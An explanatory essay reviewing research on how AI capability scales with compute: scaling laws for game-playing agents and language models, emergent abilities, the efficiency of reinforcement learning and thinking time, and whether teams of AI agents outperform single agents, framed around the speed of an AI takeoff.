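Most agents don't play against anyone, and their scores can rise unevenly for reasons unrelated to learning. In the space shooter StarPilot, an agent has to learn to aim and dodge before it can average 5 or 10 points, but needs little extra skill to reach 15 or 20. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute with which any model of the same family reaches that score. This quantity, I, followed

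I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (E_c/E)^α_E

where N is the size of the model, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Each term on the right shrinks as its resource grows. If a model is too small, more play hardly helps it, and the reverse is also true.

The law held in several video games and in a toy task of recognising handwritten digits. Hilton and colleagues also tried a one-against-one version of Dota 2, where they could compare intrinsic performance with a rating similar to Elo. The two measures agreed except at high skill, possibly because the models were nearing the best performance their design allowed. But intrinsic performance can't be used to predict how good a larger agent will be, because it is defined by the compute agents have already needed to reach a given skill.

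Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, made such predictions by comparing the scores of agents that played alone. Every agent played the same 1,024 held-out levels, and for each pair of agents, the one with the higher score on a level was counted as the winner. Elo ratings calculated from these wins rose by 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and by 224 in Craftax, a survival game with monsters and dungeons. These gains correspond to exponents of about 0.60 and 0.56.

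Zheng and colleagues fitted these lines to training runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP, then checked them against larger runs. With ten times the compute, the forecast was 41 points too high in Starpilot and 45 too low in Craftax. With a hundred times the compute, it was about 80 points too high in both games, an error of about 11 percentage points in win rate. Average scores were a much worse guide, and in Craftax a straight line didn't fit even the smaller runs.

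For models of the recommended size, the final tenfold increase in compute added about 210 points in Starpilot but only about 120 in Craftax, a little over half the usual gain. The smaller Craftax gain could be the start of a plateau or just noise, and one step isn't enough to tell which. The largest Craftax agent still scored 54.0% on the benchmark, against a previous best of 20.6%, after training on 135 billion frames instead of 4 billion.

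### How quickly an agent overtakes a fixed rival

Suppose an agent scores 20% against a rival who doesn't improve, such as a human champion. To score 80%, it must raise its odds from 1:4 to 4:1, so its strength must grow 16-fold. Since strength grows as C^a, compute must grow by a factor of 16^(1/a).

| Game | Exponent a | Extra compute needed | Time if compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
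| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 155 times | 3.6 years |
| Craftax | 0.56 | about 140 times | 3.6 years |
| Starpilot | 0.60 | about 100 times | 3.3 years |
| Hex | 1.3 | 8.4 times | 1.5 years |

Better algorithms would shorten these times. If they work like extra compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year as Genewein and colleagues estimate, overtaking would take 2.2 years with an exponent of 0.55 and 11 months with an exponent of 1.3.

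The score follows an S-shaped curve. At the Hex exponent, with compute growing fourfold each year, an agent that starts at 1% would score 6% after one year, 27% after two, 69% after three and 93% after four. Its rating rises by the same 313 points every year, but someone who saw only the results would see it go from losing nearly every game after the first year to winning most of them after the third. At an exponent of 0.55, the same change from 6% to 69% would take nearly five years.

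Once an agent wins almost every game, getting stronger barely raises its win rate. Fogelson and colleagues therefore distinguish measures with an upper limit, such as win rate against people, from measures without one, such as Bradley-Terry strength. They prove that on any measure with an upper limit, a developer with a slowly growing budget eventually catches up with a richer one. For example, a cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so a supercomputer has no advantage for that purpose.

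Suppose two developers start with equal compute, and one's compute grows fourfold a year while the other's doubles. After ten years the first has about 1,000 times as much. If the odds of winning equal the ratio of compute raised to the power 0.55, its agent would win about 98% of games against the other's. This is worrying for takeoff because some dangerous abilities are also contests. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a hacker who must adapt to active defenders.

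### Bigger networks that play worse

More compute doesn't always help. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) trained AlphaZero agents to play checkers and Oware, an African game of capturing seeds. Their ratings rose steadily as the networks got larger, then fell past a certain size. The agents hadn't reached perfect play, since Oware agents trained with other settings got higher ratings.

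Neumann and Gros trace the problem to which positions come up most often. In Connect Four, the most common positions are openings, because games soon branch into many variations. In checkers and Oware, players keep removing pieces, which leads many different games to the same few nearly empty positions. The largest Oware networks predicted results from these late positions very well but got worse at the openings. In one such network, errors on early positions fell, then rose towards the end of training.

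That is a bad tradeoff, since a simple search can handle an almost empty board while a good opening takes understanding. But the explanation is incomplete, because removing all the late positions from the training data didn't fix the problem.

Craftax showed a milder version of this pattern. The larger of two models was better at 10^14 FLOP, the smaller was better at 3 × 10^14, and the larger was better again at 10^15. Around the middle budget, agents stopped fighting monsters on the first level as they learned to enter the dungeon, which is worth more. Zheng and colleagues suspect that replacing one skill with another needs no extra model capacity, so the smaller model benefited from training on more gameplay for the same compute. They doubt that one scaling law will hold in every environment.

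Both cases are evidence against the claim that more compute automatically brings more skill. They are weaker evidence against a fast takeoff, because a developer who notices the problem can choose a different size or change the training. In Craftax, the long-run trend resumed after one more increase in budget.

### Skill that one number can't capture

Elo ratings assume that skill can be put on a single scale. Rock, paper and scissors beat each other in a cycle, so if they were players, Elo would give them equal ratings and wrongly predict even odds in every match. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that ratings can fail even without such a cycle. If Ann beats both Bob and Cal slightly more than half the time, and Bob beats Cal almost every time, Elo may wrongly rank Bob above Ann.

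*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites cycles among Go programs and in human chess, and adds that near-copies of a player can distort the ratings. This could affect scaling experiments, because their pools often contain many snapshots from the same training runs. Neumann and Gros checked for such distortions in Connect Four by rating their agents only through games against weakened versions of the perfect solver. The exponent of the power law hardly changed, so the law is probably real in that game. In a game with strong cycles, such as StarCraft II, a rising rating might partly reflect which opponents were in the pool.

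### From board games to open-ended tasks

A scaling law describes one method, and a better method can shift the whole curve. In Stratego, a war game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces, projects costing millions of dollars had failed to match the best humans. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that far surpassed the best humans and cost a few thousand dollars. A thousandfold saving is equivalent to about five years of compute growing fourfold each year, although cheaper chips may account for part of the saving.

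*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that plays an online war game with hidden territory. It trained for seven days on four graphics chips, playing only against its current self, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An earlier agent that learned from expert games and a hand-designed reward only reached the top 25. Part of the advance came from a new simulator that ran 78 times as fast as the old one on the same processor. No one could have predicted these gains by extending the old method's scaling curve, so smooth scaling laws don't rule out jumps in skill.

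Board games also give quick feedback. Hilton and colleagues tested slower feedback in their digit task by having the learning method credit each reward to more of the agent's earlier actions. Once the number of credited actions was large enough, doubling it roughly doubled the number of examples the agent needed. They also estimate that a very large Dota 2 agent would need 100 to 1,000 times as much play as a person to reach the same skill, though their agents, unlike people, started from nothing. Simulators can supply that much play in Dota, but a research project may take months to show whether an early decision was right.

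Forecasting is also harder outside games. Jones could predict results on a 9×9 board from smaller boards because the rules were identical, but developing a drug or running a company has no obvious smaller version. Researchers therefore don't know how much compute such a task needs before agents start to improve, how quickly skill will then rise with compute, or at what level it will stop rising.

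Many useful tasks, such as weather forecasting, have no opponent. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the computing power cuts the error in American three-day temperature forecasts by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit. As in chess, each tenfold increase brings a fixed gain. But 240 Elo points turn an even match into one that the stronger side wins four times out of five, while a third of a degree makes a forecast only slightly more useful. The average error fell only from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, even though the forecasters' computing power had grown nearly a trillionfold since 1956.

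## Do language models gain abilities smoothly or in jumps as they are scaled up?

Agent teams consist of language models, so what a team can do depends partly on how more compute affects those models. A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as compute grows, and researchers can forecast it well. But success at a particular task can stay near zero while compute grows by orders of magnitude, then rise quickly, and nobody can reliably predict when.

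### How prediction error falls

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gives the next token a probability of 5% has a loss of about 3.0, and one that always gives it 37% has a loss of about 1.0.

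Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with as few as 768 parameters (adjustable numbers) and as many as 1.5 billion. They found three power laws:

L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c/C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, C is compute, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first two laws each apply when the resource in the law is the only scarce one. The third applies when a developer divides compute optimally between model size and data.

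These exponents are small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times the compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) also found that loss falls roughly as compute to the power −1/20.

Kaplan and colleagues' formulas approach a loss of zero, although no model could predict every word that people will write. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore included a floor:

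L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more text.

The two teams also disagreed about how to use a larger compute budget. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model and normally shrinks towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning rate schedule for every run, so results taken partway through looked worse than they would have with a schedule that ended at that point.

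DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of that size would do better with the same compute if it trained on over four times as much text. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. It answered 67.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, over seven percentage points more than Gopher.

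So a better training recipe improved the model without any extra training compute. It also reduced the compute needed to run the model, which is roughly proportional to the model's size. Chips that could run one copy of Gopher could run about four of Chinchilla, so the same hardware could support a larger team of agents. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule works out to about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that some developers now deliberately train far past that ratio so that they are small and need little compute to run.

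### Abilities that appear late

A model's abilities can change a lot when its average loss falls only slightly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper's charts show models performing no better than chance across several orders of magnitude of compute, then clearly better than chance with more compute.

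| Ability | Model | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Solving more maths word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The largest GPT-3 model's failure on the word-meaning test misled its developers, who suggested that the basic design might be at fault. PaLM later passed the test with a similar design and about eight times the compute.

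Scale can also reverse the effect of a training method. Wei and colleagues describe a method for teaching models to follow written instructions. It made models trained with 7 × 10^21 FLOP worse but improved those trained with 10^23 FLOP. A laboratory that tried it only on small models would have abandoned it. An overhang could arise this way, because the method would already exist when somebody tried it on a large model. But Wei and colleagues expect better data to lower the scale at which some abilities appear, so an ability that first appears in a huge model may soon appear in a smaller one.

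### Is the jump in the model or in the measurement?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a task has n steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p^n.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
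|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

On a 20-step task, raising success per step from 80% to 95% raises whole-task success from about 1% to 36%. The 15-point improvement on each step looks like a new ability to someone who marks only the final answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, the apparent jump became a smooth improvement. They then kept the strict marking but set many more questions, and found that even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two ways of marking. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other gives full credit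 only if the model ranks the correct option first.

Gaps between model sizes also make the curves look steeper. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The last two differ 26-fold in size, so a rise between them could have been gradual across the sizes nobody could test.

Wei and colleagues had found the marking explanation incomplete, because emergence also appears in multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't have to get a long answer entirely right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice tests also have a threshold. A model's confidence in the right option can rise steadily, but the model gets no credit until it rates that option above all the others. When Schaeffer and colleagues re-marked some of these tests with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from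 the truth, the jumps disappeared.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) disputes that choice of score. A model that always puts 25% on each of four options gets a much better Brier score than one that always puts 90% on option A, although neither has learned anything about the questions. A smooth rise in the score might therefore reflect more evenly spread guesses instead of growing ability. The paper also found that some abilities appear only once a model's loss falls below a certain level, even under continuous measures.

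A practical reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that people usually need the whole task done. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a program with 19 correct functions and one broken one may not run. Whole-task success is therefore the better guide to when a system becomes useful or dangerous, even if the underlying improvement was steady. The two views are partly compatible, because steady improvement on the parts of a task can produce a sudden rise in success on the whole.

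Schaeffer and colleagues grant that errors aren't really independent. An agent can also check its work. If it fixed half its mistakes, its success rate per step would rise from 80% to 90%, and its success rate on the 20-step task would rise from about 1% to 12%. A modest improvement in self-correction could therefore look like a large jump in ability.

The smooth fall in average loss isn't enough to predict any of this, because Kaplan and colleagues' law averages over all kinds of text and gives no exponent for any particular skill. In the 20-step example, the loss on each step falls from 0.22 to 0.05, a factor of about 4.3. With their exponent of 0.05, that would take trillions of times as much compute. With an exponent of 0.5 for the skill in question, it would take 19 times as much. GPT-3's arithmetic improved far faster than an exponent of 0.05 would allow, so individual skills must improve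 at their own rates.

### Training on right and wrong answers

Predicting text is now only the first stage of training, called pre-training. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning and a program checks the final answer. Models gain much of their skill as agents from this stage.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 hours of chip time finding out how it scales. They trained a model with eight billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. The share it solved, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

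R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The paper's best method had a B of about 2, which means a model makes 20% of its possible gain by half of C_mid, 80% by twice C_mid and 99% by ten times C_mid. So most of the improvement comes within a fourfold increase in compute, and further training on the same problems adds little.

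The curve can forecast the later results of a training run from its earlier ones. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

The ceiling on a model's score depends on the training method. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers slowed learning at first but led to a higher final score. A larger model passed the smaller one's best score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A developer who has reached a plateau can therefore make further progress by changing the method or the model, and a curve fitted to the old run won't predict the new ceiling.

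It can also be hard to tell whether a plateau is coming. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler law with no ceiling, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the observed training runs almost perfectly, because most runs stop long before the S-curve flattens. Forecasts for up to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning, which are closer to what agents do.

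### Ord's case that this training is inefficient

A reasoning model can also spend more compute when it is used, by writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the two uses of compute in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025). He started from a pair of charts that OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, as compute grows about a hundredfold.

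Increasing thinking time a hundredfold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times the compute. That estimate roughly matches the results for the next model, o3, whose score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord's explanation is that the model learns very little from each attempt. In pre-training, the model is corrected on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and receive only a signal of whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

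At first, scaling up reinforcement learning still added little to the total compute used for training, because it started from such a small amount. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. An xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord estimated that an improvement as large as the one between successive GPT generations would take a million times more reinforcement learning, which he considered infeasible.

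The million is a rough figure. It assumes that matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training takes 1,000 times more thinking time, an estimate Ord takes partly from Jones's work on board games. But with ten times the training, Jones's Hex agents needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well, which implies that matching a hundredfold increase takes about 225 times more thinking time. Ord's method would then give about 50,000 instead of a million. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out that the underlying data are also limited. They come mostly from one company's charts, and the o1 charts had no numbers on the compute axis.

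Readers raised two further objections under a forum copy of the essay *How well does RL scale?*. One observed that if reinforcement learning wastes a constant share of compute, its curve should shift sideways without becoming less steep. So low information per FLOP can't explain the shallow slope unless the waste grows during training. Another argued that reinforcement learning raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping, so an older model might never match a newer one, however long it thinks. Ord agreed that training makes longer reasoning productive, but answered that users must then pay for that reasoning every time they use the model.

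If Ord is right about the small base, fast progress from reinforcement learning should slow once it takes up much of the training budget. But the same pattern could recur with another neglected method, such as self-play. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the length of tasks AI models can complete, points out that companies got the gains from reinforcement learning without increasing total compute any faster than before.

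### Paying for thinking time

A developer pays for training once, but for thinking time with every question. Ord gives the example of subscribers who pay about a dollar a day. If a better model needed a thousand times the thinking time, the same use would cost about $1,000 a day, and few people would buy it.

Ryan Greenblatt replied in February 2026, in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He addresses the rising cost of using models but does not address Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning. A person costs ten times as much for a ten-hour job as for a one-hour job. If a model also uses ten times as much compute on the longer job, its cost relative to the person's stays the same. Thinking time becomes a real burden only when the model's cost rises as a share of the human cost.

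Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from models handling longer tasks at a similar fraction of what a human would cost. He illustrated this with invented numbers, so the essay explains what to measure but doesn't settle the question. He allowed for exceptions, such as the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used far more compute relative to human effort. For tasks with easily checked answers, he thought it plausible that handling a task twice as long could take eight times the compute. At that rate, a task ten times as long would take 1,000 times the compute.

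Falling prices offset part of the expense. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, and another of five- to tenfold a year. After about two to three years at those rates, a hundred times as much thinking time would cost no more than the original amount did.

Ord ended his essay by suggesting that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. Progress since then has been faster than this suggests. Among the achievements of 2026, Genewein and colleagues list a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They say such results are possible today only at a steep cost, which fits Ord's view that a lot of the gain comes from compute used when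 running the models. Developers publish too little for us to tell how much came from better training.

Thinking time matters for the speed of a takeoff mainly because a laboratory can increase it without a new training run. With enough chips, the laboratory can give a hard problem a hundred times more compute the same day. If the problem is part of its own research, the laboratory isn't limited much by what subscribers will pay. It can also train the next model on any solutions that pass a check.

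### Forecasts made before training

Scaling laws for loss have passed tests. Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how best to use Gopher's compute budget before they trained Chinchilla. However, one of their three fitting methods gave an optimal size of 40 billion parameters for that budget, while Chinchilla had 70 billion. Developers can also use small runs to choose the settings for large ones. Zheng and colleagues found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate for game-playing agents follow power laws in compute.

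Scaling laws are less trustworthy far outside the range of the data they were fitted to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, treats a scaling law as a local description because the slope can differ from one range of compute to another. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the paper's own law and two earlier ones agree fairly well on the slope between about 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP, but diverge strongly beyond that. The largest training runs now use about 10,000 times as much compute as the upper end of that range.

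For specific abilities, researchers have mostly fitted the curves after the models were trained. Wei and colleagues found each threshold by testing existing models. They also showed that loss on a task can improve well before the task score does, but they could not use the loss to predict when the score would rise. The loss levels in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* also come from trained models. Once researchers know the loss level at which an ability appears, they may be able to predict which new models will have it, but this doesn't help with an ability that no model has shown.

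Larger tests could give some warning of a new ability. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will probably score zero on 100 questions, but should get about ten right out of 10,000. If the rate rises tenfold in the next model, researchers can detect the improvement while the ability is still too unreliable to be useful. They have to know which task to test, though, and running 10,000 trials is practical for arithmetic problems but not for month-long projects.

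The S-curves for reinforcement learning can forecast scores, but only for a known method on familiar kinds of problems, and the best evidence covers a doubling of compute, which takes six months if compute grows fourfold a year. The case for a fast takeoff concerns compute increases of ten to a thousand times, and no published curve for reinforcement learning on language models has been shown to forecast scores accurately over that range.

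## Are many AI agents working together more capable than one?

A team of AI agents can do better than a single agent, but the benefit depends on the task. In one set of experiments, dividing a fixed amount of compute among several agents raised scores by up to 81% on one task and cut them by up to 70% on another. Large teams have had their most impressive results on problems that can be split into parts and have answers a computer can check. The benefit of teams matters for takeoff because a developer with spare chips can add agents within hours, without waiting for a better model.

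### The argument from human organisations

Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system more capable than a large organisation of people, and they list groups of cooperating AGIs as one of four ways to reach it. A research institute can solve problems that none of its scientists could solve alone. A group of AGIs, perhaps a fully automated company, might do the same at a higher level. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to see how millions or billions of human-level agents, each running much faster than a person, could fall short of superintelligence.

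Such a group might also avoid some of the problems of human organisations. People communicate slowly, so large organisations need several layers of managers to pass information up and down. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, and copies of one model could share the same goals. Genewein and colleagues think a group's ability might grow in proportion to its size, or faster. But human groups gain a lot from having members who know different things, and it is unclear whether copies of one model can gain in the same way. Today's teams of AI agents often benefit more from working in parallel than from specialising.

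In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect any intelligence explosion to be social. They argue that past leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. In their account, primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let each generation build on the last, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, kept grain accounts without knowing what the accounting system did for the economy. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, which could copy themselves to handle parts of a problem and then combine the results.

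They also draw on their own experiments with reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. When these models work on hard problems, their written reasoning often resembles a debate between several points of view, even though developers had rewarded them only for correct answers. Encouraging the debate made the models more accurate.

History shows that groups can achieve more than individuals, but it is a poor guide to how quickly AI agents could do the same, since writing and bureaucracy developed over thousands of years. The blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) objects that groups can also make their members stupider, and gives the public debate about AI as a daily example. The finding about internal debates also weakens the case for teams, because if one model can already generate a debate by itself, adding copies of it may help less than adding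 people to a committee.

### Dividing a fixed budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the simplest kind, agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the others, agents reported to a coordinator, talked directly to one another, or did both. Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

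Teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions. Teams whose members talked directly to each other did 9.2% better at browsing the web. But every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%, at planning in a game where each step limits the next. These are relative changes, so if a single agent solved 40% of the problems, a team that did 70% worse would solve 12%.

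Communication explains part of the loss. A single agent can see everything it has done so far, while team members have to share what they know through messages that leave things out. Teams also amplified individual errors, by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and 4.4 when a coordinator checked their work before combining it.

On average, adding agents made results worse when a single agent already scored above about 45%. Those scores left less room for improvement, and coordination still used part of the budget. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains 37% of the variation in performance. The model was better at choosing between designs, and identified the best one for 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues held out for testing.

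Kim and colleagues gave every configuration the same total compute, so each member of a team of four had about a quarter of what a single agent had. The experiment therefore didn't test the effect of increasing total compute. A laboratory working on an important problem could give every extra agent its own chips, and a team that does worse than a single agent at equal compute might do better with ten times as much. The 45% threshold is also less discouraging here, because a laboratory has the most reason to assemble a huge team for problems that a single agent almost always fails.

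### When agents give the same answer

Extra agents add little if they all make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measures this with an effective team size, the number of fully independent agents that would provide as much information as the real team. The effect is named after Max Ringelmann, who found about a century ago that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard than they do alone.

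If a team has N agents and the correlation between their answers is ρ, then

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0, the agents are independent and every one counts. When ρ is 1, they all agree and the whole team counts as one agent. The correlation can change as the team grows, so Bertalanič and Fortuna model it as

ρ = c N^(−β)

Here c sets how similar the answers are, and β sets how quickly the similarity falls as more agents join. These two numbers determine what happens to a very large team:

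- If β is 0, the similarity never falls, and the effective size can't exceed 1/c however many agents join.
- If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but only as fast as N^β.
- If β is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to the number of agents.

To see which case applies, Bertalanič and Fortuna gave 1,017 maths word problems to teams of up to 30 copies of a small Qwen model. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, agents saw one another's answers before revising. In one control, each agent saw only its own earlier answer, and in another it saw answers to other problems.

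In debate, c was 0.57 and β was about 0, which caps the team at about 1.8 effective agents. When agents did not see real answers from other agents, c was between 0.33 and 0.43 and β was about 0.25. The table shows the formula's results for debate and for the more favourable control value, c = 0.33. The last row extrapolates far beyond the teams tested.

| Agents | Effective agents with debate | Effective agents without peer influence |
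|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 17 |

Going from 30 debating agents to 1,000 adds almost nothing. Without debate, extra agents keep helping, but doubling a large team's effective size takes 16 times as many agents (16^0.25 = 2).

Debate did help individual agents. On the maths problems, the share that switched from wrong answers to right ones was about eight percentage points higher than the share that switched from right to wrong. But agents that reconsidered their own answers without debating ended up within three points of the debaters. Most of the benefit credited to debate therefore seems to come from reconsidering.

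The effective sizes in the table count different answers whether or not they are correct, so a team that is wrong in 30 different ways scores highly. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how often agents were right or wrong together and found that even teams without debate reached a hard ceiling. Mixing Qwen, Llama and Ministral models was the only change they tried that raised the ceiling. This supports the view that human groups benefit from differences between their members.

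The law also makes team performance easier to forecast, since results from teams of up to five predicted the ceiling for teams of 30. But the law describes agents that all answer the same question. If each agent proves a different part of a theorem, the team doesn't need varied answers to the same question, so the ceiling may not apply.

### What coordination costs

When agents read everything their teammates write, token use grows faster than team size. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had one to eight agents speak in turn for three rounds, with each agent reading the whole conversation so far. Doubling the number of agents doubles both the number of messages and the amount each agent has to read, so token use grows as the square of team size. Eight agents use about 16 times as many tokens as two.

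Accuracy rose and then fell as more agents joined. On abstract algebra, teams built from a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. Li and colleagues padded the conversations to equal length in this test, so longer texts can't explain the decline. However, each score comes from 17 questions asked three times, and the difference between four agents and eight is just four answers out of 51. A Llama model's accuracy on logical reasoning fell further, by 27 points between one agent and eight.

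Teams of small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, didn't reliably beat a single agent. Teamwork may help only once models reach a certain level of ability, in which case better models could suddenly make teams worthwhile. But Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which the advantage of teams shrank as models improved, because strong models could do the job alone.

Software projects have the same communication problem. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of one to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens used per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose, while total tokens rose throughout. Eight agents form 28 pairs that might need to communicate, and 32 agents form 496. Wu and colleagues reduced this traffic by sending most messages through a coordinator, but the projects then took longer. The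 team size with the lowest token use per agent may not produce the best software.

### Buying speed with tokens

Toby Ord's September 2026 essay *Swarm Scaling* compares teams of AI agents with single agents. According to results quoted in the newsletter *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), a team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to do equally well. Each member used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could finish in about half the time.

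More generally, Ord estimates that ten agents achieve about as much as one agent using three to five times as many tokens. In symbols, N agents achieve about as much as one agent using N^λ times as many tokens, where λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. Economists use the same exponent for human research, where it measures how much researchers get in one another's way. Ord had hoped that λ would be lower for AI agents, because that would make an intelligence explosion less likely.

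The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he agrees that more agents solve many problems faster, but finds that their ability to solve harder problems improves very little as teams grow, and may stop improving. He therefore doubts that even a billion copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, though he warns that the data are limited.

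Naam's distinction matters less for takeoff than it might seem, because a team that does a year's work in a month leaves institutions less time to respond, even if one agent could eventually have done the same work. The distinction becomes important when progress depends on an idea that the model almost never has, since running more copies then only produces failures faster.

### A million agents without a task

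The largest test of simply adding more agents is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) examined its public records in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*. Of its 1.6 million registered agents, 174,458 were active. They had written 2.36 million posts, 93.5% of which received no reply.

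The discussions that did take place were mostly one-sided. A few popular agents attracted comments from many others, who seldom talked among themselves. Lu and colleagues measured how equally members of a group took part, and Moltbook scored 0.41, while face-to-face contacts at a conference scored 0.69. They conclude that how agents are connected limits a group more than its members' ability does.

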